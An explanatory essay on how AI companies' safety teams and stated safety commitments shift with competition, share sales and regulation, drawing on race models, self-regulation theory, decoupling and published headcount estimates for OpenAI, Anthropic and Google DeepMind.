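# How AI companies' commitment to safety teams changes with markets and politics

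## What a safety team is and what counts as commitment

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known. Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta and xAI also develop their own models. A safety team is a named group of employees at one of these companies whose main job is to study or reduce the harm its models could do.

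Over the past decade, AI companies' safety teams have grown, merged and closed. Meanwhile, small laboratories became businesses that sell shares to the public, and governments first asked for promises and later wrote laws. When a company closes a safety team, critics tend to see it as a sign that the company has put commercial goals ahead of safety, while companies tend to answer that the work continues elsewhere in the organisation. Checking either claim requires first deciding which work counts as safety and which changes at a company would count as weaker commitment.

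### The kinds of work called safety

Alignment research tries to make a model do what its developers intend. Much of it concerns training methods; another branch, mechanistic interpretability, builds tools to turn a model's internal numbers into concepts a person can follow. Staff who test for dangerous capabilities try to find out before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards against misuse are the filters, trained refusals and account monitoring that keep users from getting such help. Responsible AI covers bias, fairness, privacy and other present harms, and some companies have a separate team for it. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards.

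Most of the public argument concerns the largest harms. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, put the lower bound at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which they consider consistent with Californian law and with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is vastly worse than dozens of casualties, but a company document can group the two risks together. Anthropic (2026) did so in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the document (Form S-1 in the United States) that a company must publish before selling shares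 to the public. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Any count of safety work depends on which kinds it includes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on building systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Of these, 31 (39%) dealt with enhancing human feedback. In the best-known technique in this category, people rate a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer. The technique began as safety research, but it also made chatbots more helpful to customers. Excluding the whole category as product development would leave 49 papers, but would be too strict, because the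 category also includes methods that were too immature to improve any product then on sale, such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues concede that safety research has no clear boundary with capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful), so one decision about what to include can change a count by more than a third. Their definition excludes work on systems already in use and technical measures against the theft of models, and their method misses unpublished research.

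In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) defined safety differently. They searched the technical documents of seven model series, from 2022 to 2025, for keywords on discrimination, harmful content, false information and malicious use, which included cyberattacks and weapons. Loss of human control was not among their topics. Their definition therefore includes work on bias, which Delaney and colleagues exclude, but omits research on whether models seek power, which Delaney and colleagues include. The two definitions overlap mainly on misuse. Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that the companies barely address two further harms, addiction to AI systems and the loss of skills through relying on them. They suspect that companies favour harms that the law already covers, that put customers off, or that are easy to detect in a piece of text, though they call this list of reasons largely their own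 perception.

Estimates of safety staff differ even more. The forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts technical safety work separately from non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its technical count includes only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and its author concedes that this could miss many people who do such work some of the time. It lists the equivalent of 15 full-time workers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Olson (2026) published what she called a rough estimate in March 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of her column, she counted about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 of them at OpenAI. Hiring alone is unlikely to have multiplied OpenAI's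 safety staff by thirteen in about a year. Most of the gap probably comes from what each author counted, and Mentat objects that Olson's total isn't based on a definition of safety. Her figure works out at 3.4% of the workforce. This percentage is a safety share, which means safety staff divided by all staff or, for research, safety output divided by all output.

Classifying research with a model still involves judgement. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a model to estimate, from the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the probability that each was about safety, then rounded each probability to yes or no. A paper that serves both safety and product development therefore counts either entirely as safety research or not at all.

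### Dedicated teams and embedded staff

A dedicated team groups safety workers under their own leader. Embedded safety staff work within research and product teams and usually report to those teams' managers.

The argument for a dedicated safety team is partly about independence. An employee whose promotion depends on a manager with a product to ship has a reason to say the test results are fine. Giving the team a separate leader weakens that incentive. A dedicated team can also consider the results of different tests together. Three specialists in separate departments might each pass a model that is moderately useful in biology, moderately good at hacking and moderately able to work unsupervised, although the combination would worry anyone who saw all three results.

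Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, made this second point about OpenAI in August, after the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk, and given biological and cyber risk to separate owners in existing teams. As a result, Constantin wrote, "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for each area report to the company's head of safety. By that account, one person still sees all the risk areas, but an executive with several subordinates may not do the work that a team did.

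The argument for embedding safety researchers in the group that trains a model is that they can influence decisions early. By the time a separate team receives a finished model to test, colleagues have chosen the training data, set the training goals and perhaps announced a release date. The team can object, but it can't easily redesign the model. An embedded researcher can change the data in the first week, and hears of plans that nobody would think to send to another department. The drawback is that the researcher also has to meet the group's deadlines.

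When a company merges its safety team into another group, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether its commitment to safety has grown or shrunk. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, that OpenAI was putting safety and research under a single new vice-president. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that later in the year the company also folded its robotics staff into broader research and product groups, saying the change would speed up robotics. OpenAI was also under pressure at the time to rein in spending and drop side projects. Integration may therefore mean that a subject has become central to a company, that the company wants fewer separate things to pay for, or both.

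The choice also affects what outsiders can measure, because they can count the members of a dedicated team but can hardly see embedded staff. A reorganisation may therefore bring the visible count to zero even if everyone keeps the same tasks. It may also hide a real loss, because nobody outside would notice if an embedded researcher's safety work fell from forty hours a week to ten.

### Four meanings of commitment

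When people say a company's commitment to safety has weakened, they may be referring to what the company says about safety, who works on its safety team, what resources the team has, or whether the team has the authority to delay a release. These can change independently, and much of the disagreement about particular companies comes from treating a change in one as proof of a change in another.

What companies say about safety ranges from speeches to documents with some legal force. Public emphasis is how often and how prominently a company speaks of catastrophic risk, and it does not bind the company to anything. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes openly to a government or the public, with no law to enforce it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) recounts that leading AI companies made such promises to the Biden administration. Seventeen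 Chinese companies signed their own set in December 2024.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the company applies safeguards chosen in advance. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and governments have since taken up the idea. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, that has required large developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a framework and follow it. Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

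Some companies also write a purpose into their legal form. The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* describes a public benefit corporation as a corporate form that tries to balance social benefit with profit. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as "Anthropic, PBC", incorporated in Delaware. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation must state a specific public benefit, and Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the improvement of humanity. A purpose that broad rules out very little, and it allows directors to put safety ahead of profit without obliging them to.

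On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, only its stated commitment to safety changed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and to "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not commit to a number of staff, a budget or a rule about who decides. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus from a few weeks earlier as meaning that Anthropic would slow its pace only together with the rest of the industry. On that reading, Amodei's promise went further than the prospectus.

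A company can reassign safety staff without changing what it says about safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in several OpenAI teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change, and OpenAI's public position is that the Preparedness team still exists. Hiring elsewhere can also lower the share of employees who work on safety, without any dismissals or changes to policy. If a company with 40 safety workers among 1,000 employees hires 1,000 engineers, that share drops from 4% to 2%.

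Resources are money and computing time, meaning hours on the specialised chips that researchers need to train and test large models. A safety team can keep all its members and still lose most of its usefulness if other groups get the chips. Money can also change without the other parts of commitment, and Anthropic is again the example. Replying to the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed acts that had cost the company something, including a contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these acts were expensive. But giving stock to a fund doesn't add researchers to a safety team or give anyone a veto over a release.

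Authority means that some person or body can delay training or release without being overruled. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft of its weights. The delay did not require a larger safety team or a new promise, and the prospectus warned investors that such pauses could reduce revenue. Authority and written promises can even change in opposite directions. Calvin's complaints included the third version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which no longer commits the company to slow or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is under control, while Amodei's list included holding back a model called Mythos.

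A training delay is good evidence that somebody at Anthropic could stop the work, but it doesn't show whether a safety team could. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders keep lasting control through a special class of shares and, together with employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to guard the company's public purpose.

### Market and political conditions, 2015 to December 2026

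People usually explain changes in any of the four by pointing to a dated event outside the safety team. The most recent events of this kind are share sales. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sale raised a record sum, more than the June sale by SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit | Public record |
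| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | Public record |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation | Willison |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public record |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden administration | Associated Press |
| August 2023 | China's Interim Measures on generative AI services take effect | Zhang and colleagues |
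| January 2025 | Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as US president | Public record |
| July 2025 | The European Union publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Zhang and colleagues |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act; a US executive order takes aim at state AI laws | Zhang and colleagues |
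| June 2026 | SpaceX raises $75 billion in its first public share sale | CBS News |
| November 2026 | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in its first public share sale | CBS News |

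## What models of competition and regulation predict

A share sale or a change of president can affect a safety team only by changing somebody's incentives. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have described several ways this could happen, with different effects. Tougher competition should reduce safety work if caution slows a company down, but it could increase it if careful companies find it easier to attract customers and researchers.

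### The race model

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's speed is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

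Building an AI that works is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. The follower therefore does not overtake if

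s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

This rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets s to D/e, or to 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, because winning at a safety of 0.2 is worth 0.2, the same as staying behind (half of 0.4). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the lead to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5 would have the same effect.

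The follower is less careful than the leader in both cases. It has to stay close enough to threaten the leader, so its safety is 0.2 in the first case and zero in the second. If the model describes AI companies, we can expect those slightly behind to take the fewest precautions, while a company far ahead can be careful and still keep its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the effects of having more teams and of having less information. The table shows results from their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

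| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because the runner-up tends to be closer behind. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

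"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) found, surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team with no such information can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, and it probably wouldn't if capabilities vary widely. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that caution could lose it the race. The paper suggested that AI researchers at the time were close to having no information, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that sell their models to the public are now closer to knowing each other's capabilities, at least for the models they have released.

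### Testing the assumptions

The race in the model ends, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, that real companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. Companies in such a race still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the gap is small. The three researchers are less sure that being first is worth much, because a later entrant can copy the front-runner's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Where those advantages are large, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to give up safety for it.

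*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats every disaster as a disaster for all the teams. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a race model in which the risk falls only on the careless developer, but reports that spreading the harm to others leaves its results unchanged. In the two-team race above, who bears the harm would matter. If the leader's failure ruined only the leader, and the follower valued the chance to take over the market at 0.5, the follower would find staying behind more attractive. With enmity of 1, the leader could then raise its safety from 0.2 to about 0.47 without losing. The race to cut precautions should therefore be worse for harms that everyone shares, such as an engineered pandemic, than for a leak of customer data, which mostly hurts the company responsible.

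Another problem is that s is a probability that nobody can observe. Applying the model to safety teams requires assuming that safety staff reduce risk and slow the company down, but some of them don't slow it down. People who work on human feedback, for example, also improve the company's products, so a racing company has good reason to keep them. The model implies cuts to work that delays a release, such as long tests for dangerous capabilities. The total number of safety staff could stay the same while that work shrank.

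*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments or companies that see the harm of coming second as infinite will rationally dismantle safety guardrails to go faster. It offers some evidence for this trade-off, citing the researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 over commercial deadlines. Those resignations fit the race model, but they would also fit a company that had simply lost interest in safety.

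### Races in which companies can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real companies watch each other and can change course, so if one slows down, its rival may too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

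In this game, self-interest alone can make firms slow down. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome that Fudenberg and Koh find. If the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. Pacing means the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In between, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

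If racing is dangerous enough, two firms can earn more by slowing down together. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances at 60% of top speed. Slowing to match safety knowledge means giving up 40% of that growth, or 4 percentage points a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 4% a year, both firms would earn more by slowing down together. Each could still be tempted to break away, because its own profits grow faster when its rival stands still.

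Public alarm therefore slows this race only if managers share it. If managers think the yearly risk is 1%, the firms' behaviour stays the same however frightened the public is. The game also has no safety teams, because the firms cannot affect how fast safety knowledge grows. But faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, so safety research could encourage restraint even at companies that did none of it.

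Information has the opposite effect here from its effect in the 2013 model. If a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so seeing a close rival only gives it a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other's moves, seeing a rival also lets a firm react if the rival stops being careful. Frontier AI companies look more like the second case, because they release new models repeatedly and keep their best ones private for a time.

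*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons companies go too fast. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market, and it bears only part of the extra danger it creates. In the paper's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting the computing power each may put into capabilities research would extend that to 69 months. If Gan removes the contest for the market before the other cause, this eliminates more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when he averages over both orders of removal, and 44% if he also assumes that catastrophe is less likely to begin with.

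These figures are not estimates of real risk, and Gan doesn't present them as such. He took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities research. Competition therefore accounts for any haste that the other forces don't produce, so its large role was partly built into the model.

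In Gan's model, each company starts by devoting 5% of its computing power to safety research. Forcing all of them to raise this to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on speed cuts it to about 4%. If these estimates are roughly right, a company can multiply its safety resources and still leave most of the danger, so a large safety team is weak evidence that a company is careful overall. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

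### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Politics can give a company a reason to spend on safety before any law exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studies companies that restrain themselves to prevent regulation. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes money and effort. If a company has already cut some of its pollution, they would gain less from a law and may decide that lobbying isn't worthwhile. The company therefore only has to cut enough to deter them from lobbying, even if they still want deeper cuts.

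They tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States and found that a greater threat of regulation led firms to cut their releases. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups. This is a reasonable proxy, but places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, which could also explain the cuts.

The following simplified illustration is not Maxwell and colleagues' own model, but it shows the logic. A company chooses a level of voluntary safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs it ks²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. If it does nothing, lawmakers will regulate with probability p, and the law will cost it C. Voluntary safety lowers that probability to p(1 − s). The company therefore minimises

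ks²/2 + p(1 − s)C

At safety level s, a small increase in safety costs the company ks per unit and saves it pC per unit. The company therefore does best at s = pC/k, where the two are equal, as long as that is below 1. With k = 10, C = 8 and a 50% chance of regulation (p = 0.5), s is 0.4. If an election then cuts the chance of regulation to 10%, s falls by 80%, to 0.08, even though the company's technology is as dangerous as before.

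The illustration leaves out rivals. Suppose four companies face the same law, and its probability depends on their average safety. Each company pays the full cost of its own precautions, but they affect that probability only a quarter as much as they would if it were the only company. With an even chance of regulation, its best level of safety therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Competition can weaken voluntary safety even when companies aren't racing for speed.

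A company's motive to forestall a law also depends on whether it can still prevent that law. Once lawmakers have decided to act whatever companies do, this motive gives companies no reason to do more than the law requires. Forestalling should therefore be strongest when a law is likely but not yet settled. The natural period to look for it would be between the first voluntary commitments in 2023 and the Californian law of 2025.

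Some economists read voluntary agreements in nearly the opposite way. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that when governments offer firms modest help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals, they may be using a weak tool because opponents have blocked stronger ones. On this view, a voluntary agreement can be a sign that no law is coming. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary restraint, including fewer inspections, protection from lawsuits and boycotts, and prompting stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A company that is already careful might welcome a law that its competitors would find expensive. The promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration could fit any of these accounts, and their timing alone isn't enough to tell which applies.

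### Customers, courts and regulators

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to be careful. Askell and colleagues group these reasons under customers, liability and regulation, and ask why they may be weaker for AI.

Customers pay more for a safe product if they can tell that it is safe, but with AI they mostly can't. A bank that buys access to a model can check whether it answers questions correctly, but it can't check whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Even the model's developers may not know. Waiting to see which products cause harm is a poor method if the harm is catastrophic. The people at risk may not be customers, in which case those who pay the company have little reason to complain on their behalf.

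When buyers can compare how careful companies are, competition pushes companies towards safety. Askell and colleagues use a simple game to show when a company will be careful if it expects others to be. In a version with invented numbers, two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers leave a careless company when they can see a careful one to switch to, which cuts the lone careless company's earnings from 4 to 2. A company can now expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks its rival will probably be careful too. But if both are careless, customers have no careful company to switch to, and each company still earns 1.

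Liability, which is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause, works badly for the largest harms. A company with assets of $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this among the distortions that could lead frontier AI companies to take too little care. He adds that safety research benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, so each company does too little. Similarly, an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, would damage the reputation of the whole industry, not only the company responsible. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

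A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so raising tens of billions of dollars by selling shares gives it more to lose in court. That should make it more careful about harms that would once have bankrupted it, but its new shareholders may want faster growth. Neither the race model nor the theory of liability shows which effect is larger.

Regulation can repair some of these weaknesses. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation helps explain why drug companies, which also gain from moving quickly, haven't raced each other to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers together have raised the lowest standard that a drug company can get away with. In the race model, a binding rule stops the follower from winning by being careless, so the leader has less reason to be careless too. But regulators may understand the technology less well than the companies do, and may act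 too slowly. AI companies can also threaten to move abroad.

Most of the paper's analysis assumes that companies care only about money, which it describes as a kind of worst case and not plausible. Founders and employees usually have some wish to do good, and this nearly always favours caution. The paper adds that treating companies as purely greedy may be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to behave badly has less reason to behave well.

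### Recruitment

Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and some of them care about what those models will do. Askell and colleagues note that technology employees have shown great concern about the social effects of their work, but they don't offer a theory of how this affects recruitment. Suppose 200 researchers would each want an extra $200,000 a year to work at a company without a credible safety team. Having such a team would then save the company $40 million a year in pay, even if the team never prevented an accident.

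On this account, tougher competition for researchers should enlarge safety teams, whereas the race model implies the opposite. Both can hold at different times. When a few hundred people can each choose between several employers, companies risk losing them by ignoring their opinions about safety. If the company grows to thousands of staff, or if most good applicants no longer care about catastrophic risk, the safety team becomes much less useful for recruiting. Employees who want a strong team can also threaten to leave, but this works only if their departure would hurt the company.

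### Decoupling

A company that wants a safety team to attract recruits or reassure lawmakers needs the team to exist and look serious, but has less need for it to change anything. This can lead to decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally declares and what it does. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why so many organisations have the same departments and rules whether or not these help with the work.

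Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures that people around them regard as proper. These structures earn trust from employees, applicants, investors and governments, and protect the organisation from claims of negligence. Their examples include safety departments and "No Smoking" signs, which protect a building's owner even if nobody enforces them. Economic forecasts can likewise reassure investors even if no one reads them. Because following every formal rule would get in the way of daily work, organisations let that work depart from the rules and avoid checking closely how far it has done so.

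The theory applies best where outsiders can't easily judge the results. A company can't fake better coding ability in a new model for long, because anyone can see how well it writes code, but almost nobody outside the company can see whether its safety research has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. This suggests that decoupling is more likely in safety than in product development. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while their actual practice varies. AI companies would then have similar frontier safety frameworks but give safety work very different amounts of staff and computing time.

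Decoupling need not be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence decoupled structures create is "in no way fraudulent", and that it can lead people to do their best informally. A researcher who joins because of a company's safety promises may improve a model in ways that don't appear on an organisation chart. Like embedded safety staff, this work is hard to count.

Meyer and Rowan expect organisations whose formal structures are decoupled from their actual work to keep inspection to a minimum, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. This suggests that a company is unlikely to have a safety team only for show if it gives outside inspectors wide access and publishes findings that embarrass it. An audit alone is weaker evidence, because inspectors may also prefer to take things on trust.

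### What each account predicts

In the table, "words" means how much a company says and promises about catastrophic risk, and "staff" means people who spend their time reducing that risk. Several entries depend on the assumptions above, particularly the race model's assumption that safety staff slow down releases. If competition, pressure or alarm falls, the predictions reverse, except that a company may be slow to withdraw promises it has published.

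| Account | Competition rises | Political pressure rises | Public alarm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | Words: no prediction. Staff: fall | Words: no prediction. Staff: rise only if a rule binds all rivals | Words: no prediction. Staff: no change unless managers share the alarm |
| Forestalling a law | Words and staff: fall if rivals share the benefit | Words and staff: rise while companies can still prevent the law | Words and staff: rise if alarm makes a law more likely |
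| Customers | Words: rise. Staff: rise only if buyers can check safety | Words and staff: little change | Words: rise. Staff: rise if buyers can check safety |
| Liability | Words and staff: no clear prediction | Words: unclear. Staff: rise if lawmakers widen liability | Words: unclear. Staff: rise if lawsuits become more likely |
| Recruitment | Words and staff: rise if companies compete for researchers who care about risk | Words and staff: little change | Words and staff: rise if researchers share the alarm |
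| Decoupling | Words: little change. Staff: fall | Words: rise. Staff: little change without inspection | Words: rise. Staff: little change |

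## Counts of staff, job adverts, papers and computing time

Testing these predictions requires figures for staff and resources, which AI companies seldom publish. Outsiders have therefore counted what they can see, such as LinkedIn profiles, job adverts and research papers. They can hardly see computing time, so those figures come from the companies or from people who have worked there.

### Headcounts

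The figure of 373 safety workers in Olson's March 2026 column comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. She commissioned the count after the companies declined to share staff numbers with her, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Its definition of safety included aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure, and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis.

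The column itself states no percentage, and because it puts the combined workforce at "more than" 11,000, the share could be slightly below 3.4%.

Glass.ai's method could overcount or undercount safety staff. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Bug bounty participants usually aren't employees, so the 373 may include people who aren't among the 11,000. But a search of public pages misses anyone who has no profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety.

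OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that it embeds safety across its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the real number. That is plausible, since embedded staff are hard to count from outside, but outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic knows the real number and won't publish it.

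The reprint gives a separate figure only for Anthropic. According to Mentat's summary, around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, which would leave about 54 for Google DeepMind and xAI together. Google DeepMind has about 4,000 staff, according to Mint, so even if all 54 worked there, they would make up less than 1.4% of the total. Google DeepMind may have very few safety staff for its size, or its safety researchers may call themselves research scientists on LinkedIn. If they do, the differences between companies would reflect job titles more than priorities.

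The September 2025 forum analysis of the safety field gave much lower figures for Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15), and estimated 40 for Anthropic. One reader, surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked where they came from. The author replied that one approach had been to estimate how many full-time people each company's research agenda and publications implied. This method makes a team that publishes little look small. The author added that both companies' fast growth could also have made the figures too low.

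Another reader, an academic, objected that the analysis measured how many people work at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. That misses plenty of safety work done elsewhere and includes some people at safety organisations who do other things. The reader expected the missed work to be the larger error, and the author agreed with the criticism. The analysis counted 50 technical safety workers at the British government's AI Security Institute, more than at any of the companies, which is hard to believe if the companies' embedded staff count at all.

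Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until the spring of 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) and that about 16 were left. Kokotajlo knew his colleagues and what they worked on, an advantage over a search of LinkedIn. But he had resigned because he lost confidence in the company, and he was no longer there to see whom it hired.

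| Who counted | When | Safety staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | OpenAI: about 16, down from about 30 | Knowledge of colleagues |
| Forum analysis | September 2025 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 | Research agendas, publications and websites |
| Glass.ai, in Mint | March 2026 | 373 at four companies, of whom 119 at Anthropic | Public profiles, websites and news |

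The rows don't form a trend. Reading them as one would imply that Anthropic's safety staff tripled in six months. Of the three, only Kokotajlo's estimate compares two dates using the same definition, so it is the best evidence here of a change, although it covers one company and relies on his memory.

### The rest of the workforce

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on how many other people a company employs. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its registration statement reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

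Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic had 100 safety workers at the first date and 300 at the second. Its safety staff would have tripled, but their share of the workforce would have fallen from 10.6% to 5.7%. To keep the share at 10.6%, Anthropic would have needed about 564 safety workers by September 2026. The company could truthfully say that it had more safety workers than ever, even if a critic correctly pointed out that their share had almost halved.

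When a company grows this fast, its safety team can expand quickly and still become a smaller share of staff. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. The forum analysis estimated that full-time technical safety jobs across the field were growing by 21% a year. If Anthropic's safety staff had grown only at that rate, their share of its headcount would have fallen by 55% over that year without anyone leaving.

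The same figures can be used to estimate what share of Anthropic's staff Glass.ai counted as safety workers. Growth of 170% implies that Anthropic had roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025. If it then grew steadily, it had about 3,200 in March 2026, when Olson's column appeared, and the 119 safety workers Glass.ai counted would have been 3.7% of them. If the true share was 10%, Glass.ai missed nearly two in every three safety workers.

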